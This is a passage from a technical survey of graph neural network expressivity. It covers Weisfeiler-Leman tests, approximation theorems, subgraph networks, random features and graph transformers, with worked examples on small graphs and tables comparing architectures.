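2. Add up these distances over all $G'$. The sum $d_G(X)$ is 0 exactly when $X$ is a copy of $G$.
3. Let $\delta$ be half the smallest non-zero value of $d_G$. Then $\mathbb 1_G(X)=\max(1-d_G(X)/\delta,\,0)$ is 1 on the copies of $G$ and 0 on all other graphs.
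4. Take one graph $G$ from each isomorphism class and form $f(X)=\sum_G f(G)\,\mathbb 1_G(X)$.

Every step uses only sums, multiplication by constants and the function $\max(x,0)$, so two added layers are enough to compute $f$ exactly.

There are four unlabelled graphs on three vertices up to isomorphism, and the number of edges, $e$, separates them. For the path, the sum in step 2 is $3|e-2|$, which is 6 on the empty graph, 3 on the graph with one edge, 0 on the path and 3 on the triangle, so $\delta=1.5$ gives the indicator of the path. The number of connected components is then the sum of 3 times the indicator of the empty graph, 2 times that of the graph with one edge, and the indicators of the path and the triangle.

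This network is a lookup table with one entry per isomorphism class. It would need 12,005,168 entries for unlabelled graphs on ten vertices. Very small separations also make the network sensitive to rounding error. If the smallest non-zero value of $d_G$ is $10^{-10}$, step 3 multiplies by 20 billion, and any rounding error grows by the same factor.

Real-valued labels allow infinitely many graphs, so the sum in step 2 would have infinitely many terms. Chen and colleagues avoid this by restricting the labels to a compact (closed and bounded) set. Each $h_{G'}$ is continuous, so it also separates $G$ from every graph in some neighbourhood of $G'$. By compactness, finitely many of these neighbourhoods cover all graphs except those very close to a copy of $G$, so a finite sum is again enough. The construction now takes three added layers and only approximates $f$.

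### Networks that miss some pairs

No practical network separates all non-isomorphic graphs, so we need a version of the theorem for networks that cannot separate some pairs. Azizian and Lelarge proved one by generalising the Stone-Weierstrass theorem. The classical theorem applies to sets of continuous real functions on a compact space that contain the constants and are closed under sums and products. Such a set can approximate every continuous function on the space if and only if it separates every two points.

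Their version replaces sums and products by two conditions that most classes of networks meet. We must be able to run two networks side by side and join their outputs, and to apply any multilayer perceptron at the end. For $k$-order folklore networks (k-FGNNs) with $k\ge2$, on a compact set of graphs with $n$ vertices, the result is that

$$\overline{k\text{-FGNN}}=\{f \text{ continuous and invariant}: f(G)=f(H)\text{ whenever k-FWL does not separate } G \text{ and } H\}.$$

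The bar denotes all functions the networks can approximate to any accuracy, with the same error bound on every graph in the set. The same theorem holds for k-IGNs with k-WL and for message-passing networks with colour refinement.

One inclusion holds because if k-FWL does not separate $G$ and $H$, every k-FGNN gives them the same output, and so does any limit of k-FGNNs. The other inclusion means that these unseparated pairs are the only obstacle to approximation. On a finite set of graphs, we can prove it with the four steps above, using one indicator for each group of graphs that k-FWL does not separate instead of one for each isomorphism class.

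The theorem turns the earlier results on pattern counts into results on computing them, for graphs up to any chosen size.

| Networks | Can approximate, for example | Cannot approximate, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Message passing | number of stars with three leaves | number of triangles |
| 2-FGNN (PPGN) | number of triangles or of 7-cycles | number of 8-cycles or of copies of $K_4$ |
| 3-FGNN | number of copies of $K_4$ | number of copies of $K_5$ |

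2-FGNNs can also approximate any continuous function of the eigenvalues of the adjacency matrix. The traces of the powers of $A$ determine the eigenvalues, and for $m\ge3$ the trace of $A^m$ is the number of homomorphisms from the $m$-cycle to the graph. Cycles have treewidth 2, so 2-FWL determines these numbers.

For planar graphs, tensors of order 3 are enough to approximate every continuous invariant function, because 3-FWL identifies all planar graphs. Azizian and Lelarge use an older bound, from which they conclude that order about $\sqrt n$ is enough.

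### One output per vertex

Some tasks need an output for every vertex, such as the charge of each atom, so the comparison test must colour vertices as well. Azizian and Lelarge colour a vertex $v$ by the multiset of the stable (k+1)-WL colours of all tuples that begin with $v$. They prove that k-FGNNs can approximate a continuous equivariant function if and only if it gives two graphs the same list of outputs whenever the test gives them the same list of vertex colours.

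The equivariant theorem also requires that, for every network in the class, the class contain the network that writes the sum of all vertex outputs at every vertex. For example, message passing can distinguish a triangle plus an isolated vertex from a three-vertex path plus an isolated vertex, but it cannot write the total number of edges at every vertex. The isolated vertex receives no messages, so its vector is the same in both graphs, and the network cannot output 3 there in the first graph and 2 in the second. Azizian and Lelarge therefore give message-passing networks a last layer that adds a multiple of the sum over all vertices.

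They also trained equivariant 2-FGNNs to match up the vertices of two noisy copies of a graph. On random regular graphs, the 2-FGNN was much more accurate than an earlier message-passing approach, which failed.

### Reading the level off a formula

Applying these theorems to a new architecture requires knowing its level, and until 2022 each architecture needed its own proof. Geerts and Reutter (2022), in *Expressiveness and Approximation Properties of Graph Neural Networks*, reduce much of this work to counting variables. They write each number that a network computes as a formula in a "tensor language". The formula may contain

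- $E(x,y)$, which is 1 if the vertices $x$ and $y$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise,
- the labels of a vertex $x$, and tests for whether $x=y$,
- sums, products, and functions such as activation functions or perceptrons,
- summation $\sum_x$ over all vertices.

Formulas with at most $k+1$ different index variables separate exactly the same pairs of graphs as k-FWL. The index variables correspond to the variables of the counting logic $C_{k+1}$, and summation replaces its counting quantifiers. As in the logic, a formula can reuse its variables.

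The number of two-step walks from a vertex $x_1$ shows how this saves variables:

$$\sum_{x_2}\sum_{x_3}E(x_1,x_2)\,E(x_2,x_3)=\sum_{x_2}E(x_1,x_2)\Big(\sum_{x_1}E(x_2,x_1)\Big).$$

The left side uses three variables, which suggests 2-FWL. The right side computes the same number with two variables by reusing $x_1$ in the inner sum. Its sums also run only over neighbours, and for such formulas Geerts and Reutter prove the stronger bound of colour refinement, with one round per nested sum. Two rounds of colour refinement therefore determine the number of two-step walks from a vertex, which is 4 for every vertex in both the six-vertex ring and the two triangles.

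Now add one factor that closes the walk:

$$\sum_{x_2}\sum_{x_3}E(x_1,x_2)\,E(x_2,x_3)\,E(x_3,x_1).$$

Its values are the diagonal entries of $A^3$, which separate the ring from the two triangles. Colour refinement does not separate these graphs, so no formula with two variables can compute these entries.

To find how many variables a formula needs, we can draw a graph with a vertex for each variable and an edge between two variables that share a factor. If this graph has treewidth $k$, $k+1$ variables are enough. The two-step walk gives a path with treewidth 1, and the closed walk gives a triangle with treewidth 2. A layer that multiplies the vertex vectors by $A^3$ has four variables along a path, so it can't separate vertices that three rounds of colour refinement leave with the same colour.

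Activation functions do not increase the separating power of a tensor language that already has sums and products, but the Stone-Weierstrass argument for approximation needs perceptrons at the end. Geerts and Reutter combine their separation and approximation results to bring the number of layers into the approximation theorem. Message-passing networks of the type introduced by Xu and colleagues can approximate a continuous function of a vertex with $t$ layers if and only if $t$ rounds of colour refinement determine that function. Geerts and Reutter also characterise the equivariant functions that k-IGNs can approximate, where Azizian and Lelarge had proved only one direction.

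### Universal networks and the tensor order they need

A class of networks is universal if it can approximate every continuous invariant function on any compact set of inputs. The first universality proofs for networks with linear equivariant layers needed tensors of very high order.

*On the Universality of Invariant Networks* (Maron, Fetaya and colleagues, 2019) starts from polynomials, which can approximate every continuous function on a compact set. Averaging a polynomial over all renumberings makes it invariant without increasing the largest error. The result is a combination of simpler polynomials, each a sum of monomials that renumbering can turn into one another. To compute such a sum for monomials of degree $k$, the network copies the $k$ factors of each monomial into one position of a k-order tensor, uses a small perceptron to multiply them and adds up all positions, so the tensor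 order equals the degree. A theorem of Emmy Noether limits this order to at most $N(N-1)/2$ for inputs with $N$ numbers, whatever the degree of the original polynomial.

*Universal Invariant and Equivariant Graph Neural Networks* (Keriven and Peyré, 2019) extended universality to equivariant functions. Its networks have a single hidden layer, and one set of weights approximates the target on graphs of all sizes up to a chosen maximum. The proof uses a Stone-Weierstrass argument, which requires products of networks. A product of two such networks isn't a network of the same form, but if the nonlinear function is the cosine, the identity $2\cos a\cos b=\cos(a+b)+\cos(a-b)$ turns the product into a sum. The proof gives no bound on the tensor order.

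By Azizian and Lelarge's theorem, n-IGNs can approximate every continuous invariant function on graphs with at most $n$ vertices, because the starting colours of n-WL already separate all non-isomorphic graphs of this size. Some $n$-tuple lists every vertex of the graph, and the tuple's isomorphism type contains the whole adjacency matrix and all labels.

| Result | Functions | Tensor order that is enough | For 6 vertices | For 100 vertices |
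|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maron and colleagues | invariant | $n^2(n^2-1)/2$ | 630 | 49,995,000 |
| Keriven and Peyré | invariant and equivariant | no bound | – | – |
| Azizian and Lelarge | invariant and equivariant | $n$ | 6 | 100 |

The first row uses the bound as Keriven and Peyré restate it for graphs, with $N=n^2$ matrix entries. The number of entries in a tensor of order 630 on six vertices would have 491 digits. Even a tensor of order 100 on 100 vertices would have $10^{200}$ entries.

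A fixed order can't be universal for graphs of every size, because a universal class must separate all non-isomorphic graphs and the Cai-Fürer-Immerman graphs require a level that grows in proportion to $n$. Order $n$ is therefore the best possible up to a constant factor. Maron and colleagues proved a lower bound of $(N-2)/2$ on the order, but for functions that need to be invariant only under even permutations of the $N$ inputs, so it does not apply to graphs. Keriven and Peyré summarize it as a lower bound of $n^2$ for graphs, which cannot be right, since order $n$ is enough.

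### How far the theorems reach

The approximation theorems hold for graphs up to a fixed size, with labels from a compact set. For example, a network that approximates a function well for labels between 0 and 1 may approximate it poorly for a label of 2.

The target function must also be continuous in the labels. This is no restriction for unlabelled graphs of bounded size, because there are only finitely many of them. But a rule such as "toxic above a certain concentration" jumps at the threshold, and no continuous network can stay close to it everywhere. *A New Perspective on the Approximation Capability of GNNs* (D'Inverno, Bianchini and colleagues, 2021) covers such functions for message passing. They prove that networks can approximate any measurable function that respects colour refinement, except on a set of inputs with small probability, where errors may be large. Their proof is constructive,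 and they criticise Stone-Weierstrass proofs for showing only that a network exists, without giving its number of layers or the length of its vectors.

The vector length a network needs depends on what its layers may compute. *Theory of Graph Neural Networks* (Jegelka, 2022) reports that a network that encodes multisets of up to $M$ real numbers by summing continuous functions needs vectors with at least $M$ coordinates to approximate every continuous function of the multiset. For message passing, $M$ is the largest degree in the graph. D'Inverno and colleagues need only one coordinate, but their layers may use very general functions, and their guarantee allows failures on unlikely inputs. Azizian and Lelarge let the vectors grow without limit as $n$ grows and leave open how fast they must grow.

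Like the separation proofs, all these proofs assume exact arithmetic and leave training aside.

### One network for every size

For some properties, no single network works on graphs of every size, although a suitable network exists for each size. For example, $n-1$ message-passing layers are enough to determine whether a vertex has a path to some red vertex in a graph with at most $n$ vertices, but a network with ten layers cannot detect a red vertex at distance 11. Uniform expressivity concerns what one network with fixed weights can compute on all graphs.

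Barceló and colleagues proved in 2020 that a message-passing network can uniformly compute a first-order property of vertices exactly when graded modal logic can express it, as Luo and Virtema (2026) recount in *Unifying approach to uniform expressivity of graph neural networks*. Formulas in this logic combine statements such as "at least three neighbours are red" using negation, conjunction and nesting.

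Two classes can separate the same pairs of graphs yet differ in the properties that a single member can compute or express. Message-passing networks whose layers may also sum over all vertices separate exactly the same pairs of graphs as the two-variable counting logic. But Hauke and Wałęga showed in 2026 that a single network of this kind can compute some first-order properties that no single formula of that logic expresses.

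Luo and Virtema introduce a general model called the template network. A template is a small pattern with a marked root, some required edges and optional forbidden ones. In each layer, a vertex receives one message for every way of placing the template in the graph with the root on that vertex and each template vertex on a different graph vertex. If the template is a single edge, this is ordinary message passing. With a triangle as a second template, the network can also count the triangles at each vertex. The triangle has two placements at every vertex of the two triangles and none in the ring, so a single network can separate these graphs and detect triangles in graphs of any size.

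For each set of templates, they define a matching version of colour refinement and a matching modal logic, with statements such as "at least $c$ placements of the template satisfy $\varphi$". Every formula of this logic has a template network that computes it on all graphs. The converse holds for networks with bounded counting, which treat all multiplicities above some fixed number as equal. Without this restriction, a network can compare two sums of any size, such as checking whether a vertex has more red than blue neighbours. Graded modal logic cannot express this because each formula contains only fixed thresholds.

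### Which level solves semidefinite programs

Qian and Morris determine the level needed for a function that people want to compute in practice. A linear semidefinite program is the problem of finding a symmetric matrix $X$ without negative eigenvalues that minimises a weighted sum of its entries, subject to linear equations. Several matrices may be optimal, so Qian and Morris take the unique optimal matrix whose squared entries have the smallest sum. The function to learn maps a program to this matrix. It is equivariant under renumbering the rows and columns together and does not depend on the order of the equations.

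They compare three tests that colour the entries of $X$, adapted from 1-WL, 2-WL and 2-FWL. The first two sometimes give the same colour to two entries whose optimal values differ, so networks at those levels cannot produce the right matrix. The test adapted from 2-FWL never does this. The proof follows a standard solver that improves $X$ step by step, and shows that entries with the same colour have equal values after every step and hence in the limit.

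A folklore test is the natural fit because the solver relies on matrix products. The solver repeatedly replaces the negative eigenvalues of a matrix $M$ with zero, and for any given $M$ some polynomial in $M$ has the same effect. Computing powers of $M$ requires sums over $w$ of products such as $M_{iw}M_{wj}$, which 2-FWL can simulate but 2-WL can't. The test can still simulate the solver if it ignores the order of the two colours from each $w$, because powers of the same matrix commute and we can average the two orders.

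Qian and Morris trained one network for each test. The table shows results for relaxations of the max-cut problem on graphs with 100 vertices. The problem is to divide a graph's vertices into two groups with as many edges as possible between them. The gap is the relative error in the objective after replacing the predicted matrix with the nearest one that has no negative eigenvalues.

| Network modelled on | Squared error, random graphs | Squared error, 10-regular graphs | Gap, random graphs | Gap, 10-regular graphs |
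|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-WL | 0.216 | 0.221 | 26.0% | 24.7% |
| 2-WL | 0.119 | 0.221 | 13.7% | 24.7% |
| 2-FWL | 0.00006 | 0.00005 | 0.11% | 0.09% |

Without the final correction, the weakest network was only 1.3% off on random graphs, but its matrices were far from satisfying the eigenvalue condition. On regular graphs, the 2-WL network did no better than the 1-WL network.

A prediction from the 2-FWL network also makes a good starting point for an ordinary solver. On max-cut problems from a public benchmark, starting from the prediction cut the solver's time by between 11% and 81%. However, the benchmark has only 13 such problems, and the network had trained on all of them. On synthetic problems with 150-by-150 matrices, it cut the time by 38%.

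### Random vertex features

We can also remove the hierarchy's limits on a message-passing network's expressive power by giving every vertex a random number as an extra label. If the numbers come from a continuous distribution, they are all different with probability 1. The network can then identify which vertex a message came from, which colour refinement cannot do.

Abboud and colleagues proved in 2021 that this makes message passing universal in a probabilistic sense. In Jegelka's statement of the theorem, let $g$ be any invariant function on graphs with $n$ vertices, and let $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ be positive. Then there is a message-passing network $F$ with random vertex features and sums over all vertices such that, for every graph $G$ with $n$ vertices,

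$$\Pr\big(|F(G)-g(G)|\le\varepsilon\big)\ge 1-\delta.$$

The probability is over the random features, not the choice of graph. Two runs on the same molecule can give different outputs, so the network is invariant only on average. The network may also depend on $n$.

The October 2026 preprint *The Expressive Power of Random-Feature MPNNs Across Graph Sizes* by Nerem, Black and colleagues studies what a single network can do when it must work on graphs of all sizes. They average the output over the random features and assume that the network is uniformly Lipschitz. This means changing every random feature by at most $\delta$ changes the output by at most $L\delta$, with the same constant $L$ for graphs of every size. Networks whose nodes average their neighbours' vectors or take the maximum meet this condition, as do networks whose nodes sum the vectors if the degrees are bounded.

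Under this assumption, rounding all random features to a finite palette of colours changes the average output by at most $L$ times the largest rounding error. The size of the palette does not depend on the size of the graph, so on large graphs many vertices must share a colour, and the features no longer identify each vertex. Nerem and colleagues conclude that no such class of networks is universal across all graph sizes.

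The counterexamples contain many copies of the ring and the two triangles, linked by Cai-Fürer-Immerman gadgets. With $q$ colours, the six vertices of a ring all get the same colour with probability $q^{-5}$, as do the six vertices of the two triangles. Both happen with probability $q^{-10}$, and that pair of blocks then gives colour refinement no information. A trial (one random colouring) is useful only if this happens in none of the pairs. With two colours and 10,240 pairs, that is true of about one trial in 22,000. The number of trials needed to tell the large graphs apart reliably therefore grows exponentially with their size, at a rate proportional to $1/q^{10}$, so adding a few colours helps far more than running a few more trials.

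They then prove that random colours and the hierarchy are incomparable. For every $k\ge2$:

- Some pair of graphs that k-FWL cannot separate is separable by a message-passing network with two colours and a single trial, with a success probability above 2/3.
- For any fixed number of colours and trials, some pair that 2-FWL separates defeats every random-colour network, in the sense that no test based on its outputs keeps the error probability at 1/3 or below.

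The proof of the first part starts with any pair of graphs that k-FWL cannot separate and attaches a path of the same length to every vertex. The random colours along each path form a binary name for the vertex at its end. With paths of 20 vertices, 100 vertices all get different names with probability above 99%. The required path length grows only logarithmically with the number of vertices. The large graphs built from rings and triangles prove the second part.

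Some useful computations do need only a few colours, whatever the size of the graph. To detect a fixed tree with $k$ vertices, the network colours the graph at random with $k$ colours and checks for a copy of the tree whose vertices all have different colours. A given copy is coloured this way with probability $k!/k^k$. There are no false positives, and about $(k^k/k!)\ln(1/\alpha)$ trials reduce the chance of missing a tree that is present to $\alpha$. For a path on four vertices and a 1% chance of a miss, 50 trials are enough for a graph of any size. The same 50 trials separate the ring from the two triangles, because only the ring contains such a path.

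## Cheaper networks placed between the levels

On a molecule with 100 atoms and 100 bonds, a round of colour refinement looks up 200 neighbour colours. A round of 2-FWL looks up two million, although an atom has only two neighbours on average. Researchers have designed many networks whose cost lies between these figures, and for the main designs there are proofs of where they stand on the hierarchy. (As before, k-WL means the test with separate multisets, so 3-WL has the power of 2-FWL.)

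### Replacing a vertex only by its neighbours

Morris, Rattan and Mutzel (2019), in *Weisfeiler and Leman go sparse*, keep the $k$-tuples of k-WL but replace an entry only by its neighbours in the graph. The update rule of this local k-WL is

$$c^{(t)}(\mathbf v)=\mathrm{HASH}\Big(c^{(t-1)}(\mathbf v),\{\!\!\{c^{(t-1)}(\mathbf v[w/1]):w\in N(v_1)\}\!\!\},\dots,\{\!\!\{c^{(t-1)}(\mathbf v[w/k]):w\in N(v_k)\}\!\!\}\Big).$$

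A network with trainable functions in place of HASH matches the test exactly, by the same kind of proof as for message passing.

Restricting replacements to neighbours lets local 2-WL separate the six-vertex ring from the two triangles in its first round, which 2-WL never does. For an adjacent pair $(u,v)$, local 2-WL replaces $u$ by each of its two neighbours. One is $v$ itself, which gives an equal pair, and the other is adjacent to $v$ in the triangle but not in the ring. Leaving out most of the replacements adds information here because the remaining ones are all adjacent to the vertex they replace, and k-WL does not record which replacements are adjacent.

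A second variant keeps all replacements but tags each one with whether it is adjacent to the vertex it replaces. It separates every pair that k-WL separates, since one can ignore the tags, and Morris and colleagues prove that it separates further pairs for every $k\ge2$. A third variant uses only neighbours, as local k-WL does, but labels each replacement tuple with the number of tuples of the same colour among all $n$ replacements at that position. On connected graphs, the third variant is exactly as powerful as the second.

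The counts make up for the missing replacements. Suppose two tuples have the same stable colour, and fix a position. We can pair their local replacements at that position so that colours and counts agree. The tuples in each pair again have equal colours, so we can take another step from both, still changing only that position. On a connected graph, such steps reach every replacement, and each step gives the count for the colour it reaches. The two original tuples therefore have equally many replacements, local and non-local together, of every colour. A disconnected graph needs one extra marked vertex adjacent to all others.

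A round takes about $n^k\cdot kd$ colour lookups, where $d$ is the average degree. For pairs in the molecule above, that is 40,000 lookups, a fiftieth of what 2-FWL needs. Morris and colleagues found that a classifier based on 2-WL took 14.3 times as long as the local version on the chemical dataset NCI1. Some of that gap is avoidable, because a 2-WL program can collect each shared multiset once. The gap was smaller for neural networks. On the molecule dataset ZINC, the 2-WL network took 2.2 times as long as the local one, and ordinary message passing took a fifth of the local network's time.

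### Keeping only tuples that hang together

Local k-WL still stores a colour for each of the $n^k$ tuples. *SpeqNets* (Morris, Rattan and colleagues, 2022) keeps only the tuples whose vertices induce a subgraph with at most $s$ connected components, and applies the local rule within this smaller set. When $s=1$, the vertices of each tuple lie within $k-1$ steps of one another, so the number of tuples grows only linearly in $n$ on graphs of bounded degree.

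A ring of 100 vertices has a million ordered triples. Keeping only those whose induced subgraph has at most $s$ connected components leaves 88,000 for $s=2$ and 1,300 for $s=1$. Setting $s=k$ keeps every $k$-tuple, since a subgraph on $k$ vertices has at most $k$ components.

Morris and colleagues prove that the tests with $s=1$ grow strictly stronger as $k$ increases, that $s=2$ is strictly stronger than $s=1$, and that $s=k$ is strictly stronger than $s=2$. In the running example, $k=2$ and $s=1$ are enough. Only 18 of the 36 pairs remain, namely the equal and adjacent ones. In a triangle, an adjacent pair has a local replacement that is also adjacent, but in the ring the corresponding pair is not adjacent and so is missing from the set.

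### Message passing on marked copies

Subgraph networks reach a similar cost by another route. They make one copy of the graph for each vertex $u$, mark $u$ in that copy and run message passing on every copy. If $h(u,v)$ is the vector of vertex $v$ in the copy that marks $u$, the basic layer is

$$h^{(t)}(u,v)=\sigma\Big(h^{(t-1)}(u,v),\ \sum_{w\in N(v)}h^{(t-1)}(u,w)\Big).$$

The readout combines the vectors within each copy, then combines the copies. One mark is enough for colour refinement to distinguish the ring from the two triangles, so this network separates them.

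Some designs delete $u$ instead of marking it, or keep only the vertices near $u$, but marking is at least as expressive as either. Papp and Wattenhofer (2022), in *A Theoretical Comparison of Graph Neural Network Extensions*, point out that a network with marks can replace every message from the marked vertices with zero, which has the same effect as deleting them. They also give a pair of graphs that only marking separates. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *A Complete Expressiveness Hierarchy for Subgraph GNNs via Subgraph Weisfeiler-Lehman Tests*, show that marking is also at least as expressive as keeping only nearby vertices, because the mark spreads by one step per round and the colours in each copy come to record the distance from $u$.

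Frasca, Bronstein and colleagues (2022) show in *Understanding and Extending Subgraph GNNs by Rethinking Their Symmetries* that 3-WL is an upper bound on the expressive power of the subgraph networks known at the time. Each copy belongs to a vertex, so renumbering the vertices renumbers the copies in the same way. The adjacency matrices of all copies therefore form a 3-order tensor, and renumbering the vertices permutes its three axes in the same way. They show that a 3-IGN can create the copies, set the marks and carry out every layer of these networks. The bound follows because 3-WL bounds 3-IGNs.

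The update rules for pairs give a shorter proof. The last column again refers to the molecule with 100 atoms and 100 bonds.

| Test | What the new colour of $(u,v)$ records besides the old one | Look-ups per round |
|---|---|---|
| Basic subgraph test | colours of $(u,w)$ for $w\in N(v)$ | 20,000 |
| Local 2-WL | the same, and separately the colours of $(w,v)$ for $w\in N(u)$ | 40,000 |
| Local 2-FWL | colours of $(u,w)$ and $(w,v)$ together, for each $w$ in $N(u)$ or $N(v)$ | up to 80,000 |
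| 2-FWL | colours of $(u,w)$ and $(w,v)$ together, for every vertex $w$ | 2,000,000 |

All four tests store 10,000 colours. A pair's colour includes whether its two vertices are adjacent, so the information in each row of the table determines that in the row above. 2-FWL therefore separates any two graphs that one of these tests separates.

### Which exchanges between copies help

Later subgraph networks also let the copies exchange information. Frasca and colleagues defined a large space of possible layers and used it to build SUN, a network that reproduces all earlier designs. Zhang and colleagues then showed that very few of the operations in these layers matter for separating graphs. Every design that contains the basic layer falls into one of six classes. The four steps below cover all six, because the order of the final pooling matters only in the first two steps.

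| Term added to the basic layer | Designs at this step |
|---|---|
| none | basic subgraph networks |
| $h(v,v)$, the vector of $v$ in its own copy | GNN-AK |
| $\sum_{w\in V}h(w,v)$, over all copies | ESAN, SUN |
| $\sum_{w\in N(u)}h(w,v)$, over the copies of $u$'s neighbours | the design of Zhang and colleagues |

Each step separates strictly more pairs of graphs than the one before it. SUN has many extra sums but separates no more pairs than ESAN, which has only one. The last step has the same power as local 2-WL, and its two sums correspond to the two multisets in local 2-WL.

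Adding the transpose $h(v,u)$, which Frasca and colleagues listed as unexplored, also puts a network in the top class. If every pair stores its transposed vector, summing these vectors over the neighbors of $v$ gives $\sum_{w\in N(v)}h(w,u)$. Transposing again gives $\sum_{w\in N(u)}h(w,v)$, the term in the last row.

A pair of 16-vertex graphs separates the first two steps. Each graph contains two copies of an eight-vertex block. The block is a ring of six vertices with two added vertices, one adjacent to both ends of a ring edge and the other adjacent to both ends of the opposite edge, which creates two triangles. The added vertices are called tips, and the two ring vertices that are not in a triangle are called corners. In graph $G$, each tip is also adjacent to both tips of the other block, and each corner to both corners. In graph $H$, each tip is instead adjacent to both corners of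 the other block, and each corner to both tips.

The basic subgraph network cannot separate $G$ from $H$. A mark in the first block may identify its tips, and the second block's tips and corners then get different colours, according to what they are attached to. But colour refinement cannot determine which colour belongs to the tips. Within a block, each tip and each corner has two neighbours among the four vertices that are neither, and each of those four is adjacent to one tip, one corner and one other of the four. Swapping tips and corners in the second block therefore changes no count, so every marked copy of $G$ has a counterpart in $H$.

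Adding $h(v,v)$ is enough to separate them. In its own copy, a tip has closed walks of three steps and a corner has none, so $h(v,v)$ can encode whether $v$ lies on a triangle. All the other copies receive this information. Each tip has four neighbours on triangles in $G$ but two in $H$.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that local 2-FWL separates some pairs that local 2-WL misses, and that full 2-FWL separates still more. Subgraph networks on single marked vertices are therefore weaker than 3-WL. They are also weaker than local 2-FWL, even though both take time proportional to $n$ times the number of edges.

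### Describing a network by the patterns it counts

All the networks on pairs in the first table except the last lie strictly between 1-FWL and 2-FWL, so a level number cannot rank them. Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Weisfeiler-Lehman*, propose a finer description, the homomorphism expressivity of a network. It is a family of patterns with two properties:

- the network fails to separate two graphs exactly when every pattern in the family has equally many homomorphisms into both;
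- for every pattern outside the family, some pair of graphs that the network fails to separate has different homomorphism counts.

For 2-FWL, the family consists of the patterns of treewidth at most 2. To describe smaller families, Zhang and colleagues build patterns out of paths called "ears". The first ear is any path. Each later ear has one or both ends on a single earlier ear, its parent, and all its other vertices are new. If both ends lie on the parent, the stretch of the parent between them is the ear's interval. In a nested ear decomposition, any two intervals on the same parent are disjoint, or one contains the other. The decomposition is strong if each interval contains all earlier ones on the same parent. It is almost strong if the only exceptions are earlier intervals consisting of a single edge.

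| Network | Connected patterns in its family | A pattern that the row above lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Message passing | trees | – |
| Basic subgraph network | those with a vertex whose deletion leaves a forest | triangle |
| Local 2-WL network | those with a strong decomposition | two triangles with an edge between them |
| Local 2-FWL network | those with an almost strong decomposition | triangle with a further triangle on each side |
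| 2-FGNN (PPGN) | those with any nested ear decomposition | three vertices, with two separate two-step paths between each two of them |

The restriction to connected patterns is needed, although Zhang and colleagues state their theorem without it. Deleting one vertex from a pattern of two disjoint triangles does not leave a forest. A subgraph network still determines the pattern's homomorphism count, because that count is the square of the count for one triangle, which the network determines. For a disconnected pattern, the vertex-deletion condition has to be checked on each component separately.

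The third row accounts for the pair $G$ and $H$. Graph $G$ contains four copies of two triangles joined by an edge, and $H$ contains none. The two graphs are the Cai-Fürer-Immerman pair with this pattern as its base graph. Zhang and colleagues prove that the same construction turns any pattern that is in one network's family but not in another's into a pair of graphs that only the first network separates.

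In the fourth row, the number of homomorphisms is a sum over ordered triples $(a,b,c)$ of mutually adjacent vertices. Each triple contributes the product of the numbers of common neighbours of $a$ and $b$, of $b$ and $c$, and of $c$ and $a$. When local 2-FWL recolours $(a,b)$, it uses the colours of $(a,c)$ and $(c,b)$ as a pair, so it can multiply the corresponding counts. Local 2-WL puts these colours into separate multisets. In the last row, the three main vertices need not be adjacent, so the test must also try replacement vertices adjacent to neither $a$ nor $b$.

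These families also show which networks suit which tasks. The basic subgraph network determines the number of cycles of each length up to 7 in a whole graph, as 2-FWL does, but the number through a given vertex only up to length 4. Its vertex outputs determine the counts of patterns that become a forest when the chosen vertex is deleted. The limit is 4 because a 5-cycle can fold onto a triangle joined by an edge to the chosen vertex, and deleting that vertex leaves the triangle. The network can therefore count the six-membered rings in a molecule, but not the number that contain each atom. Local 2-WL determines the number of cycles of each length up to 7 in the whole graph, through each vertex and through each edge.

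More powerful networks do not always match the levels either. The connected patterns of a subgraph network that marks $k$ vertices at a time are those that become a forest when at most $k$ vertices are deleted. For $k=2$, these include the complete graph $K_4$, which 2-FWL misses, but not a chain of three triangles with an edge joining each to the next, which 2-FWL covers. Neither test is therefore stronger than the other, although both are weaker than 3-FWL. Networks that follow local k-WL fit the hierarchy better, since for $k\ge2$ they lie strictly between k-WL and (k+1)-WL.

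*From Relational Pooling to Subgraph GNNs* (2023) combines the two approaches in a two-parameter hierarchy of tests. The $k,l$-WL test labels $l$ vertices in every possible way and runs k-WL on each labelled graph.

### What a transformer gets from its input

A transformer works on a set of vectors called tokens. In each layer, each token computes a score for every token, including itself, turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and uses them to average all the tokens' vectors. This calculation is called an attention head, and a layer can run several in parallel.

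Attention alone cannot distinguish two graphs that start with the same multiset of tokens, because equal tokens receive the same attention scores and the same average in every layer. *On the Theoretical Expressive Power and the Design Space of Higher-Order Graph Transformers* (2024) proves that if the tokens stand for $k$-tuples and encode only their isomorphism types, the transformer can distinguish no more graphs than the starting colours of k-WL can. With one token per vertex, it therefore cannot use the edges.

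The transformer has to get the edges from a positional encoding, an extra vector for each vertex that depends on its place in the graph. In *Aligning Transformers with Weisfeiler-Leman*, Müller and Morris (2024) require this encoding to be "adjacency-identifying", meaning that suitable weight matrices make the attention scores in each vertex's row largest exactly at its neighbours. Scaling up the scores then puts nearly all the weight on the neighbours, in equal shares, so the layer averages over them. Neighbourhoods with different sums can have the same average, so each token also contains the vertex's degree. Multiplying the average by the degree gives the sum, which lets the transformer simulate colour refinement.

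To simulate k-WL, Müller and Morris use one token per $k$-tuple. Each token combines the encodings of the tuple's vertices with the tuple's isomorphism type. The encoding must also give each vertex its largest score with its own vector and no other. Head $j$ can then identify the tuples that agree with a given tuple everywhere except possibly at position $j$, which are the ones k-WL collects for that position.

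This takes one head per position, or three for $k=3$. An earlier design by Kim and colleagues, modelled on k-IGNs, needs a head for each of the 203 equality patterns. Both take time $O(n^6)$ for $k=3$, since attention computes a score for every pair of the $n^3$ tokens. Müller and Morris reduce the number of tokens by keeping only tuples whose vertices induce a subgraph with few connected components, as in *SpeqNets*. On a ring of 100 vertices, keeping only connected triples reduces the number of scores per head from a trillion to 1.7 million.

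The encoding alone may separate graphs that the simulated test cannot. Laplacian encodings use the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of $D-A$, where $D$ is the diagonal matrix of degrees. The eigenvalues are 0, 1, 1, 3, 3, 4 for the ring and 0, 0, 3, 3, 3, 3 for the two triangles, so a transformer that receives them can separate the two graphs without any attention. The theorem on colour refinement therefore gives only a lower bound on the power of the whole model.

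The Edge Transformer gets its power from the attention itself. *Systematic Generalization with Edge Transformers* (2021) introduced it with a vector $x_{ij}$ for each ordered pair of vertices and a "triangular" form of attention,

$$a_{ij}=\sum_{l\in V}\alpha_{ilj}\,\big(V_1x_{il}\odot V_2x_{lj}\big).$$

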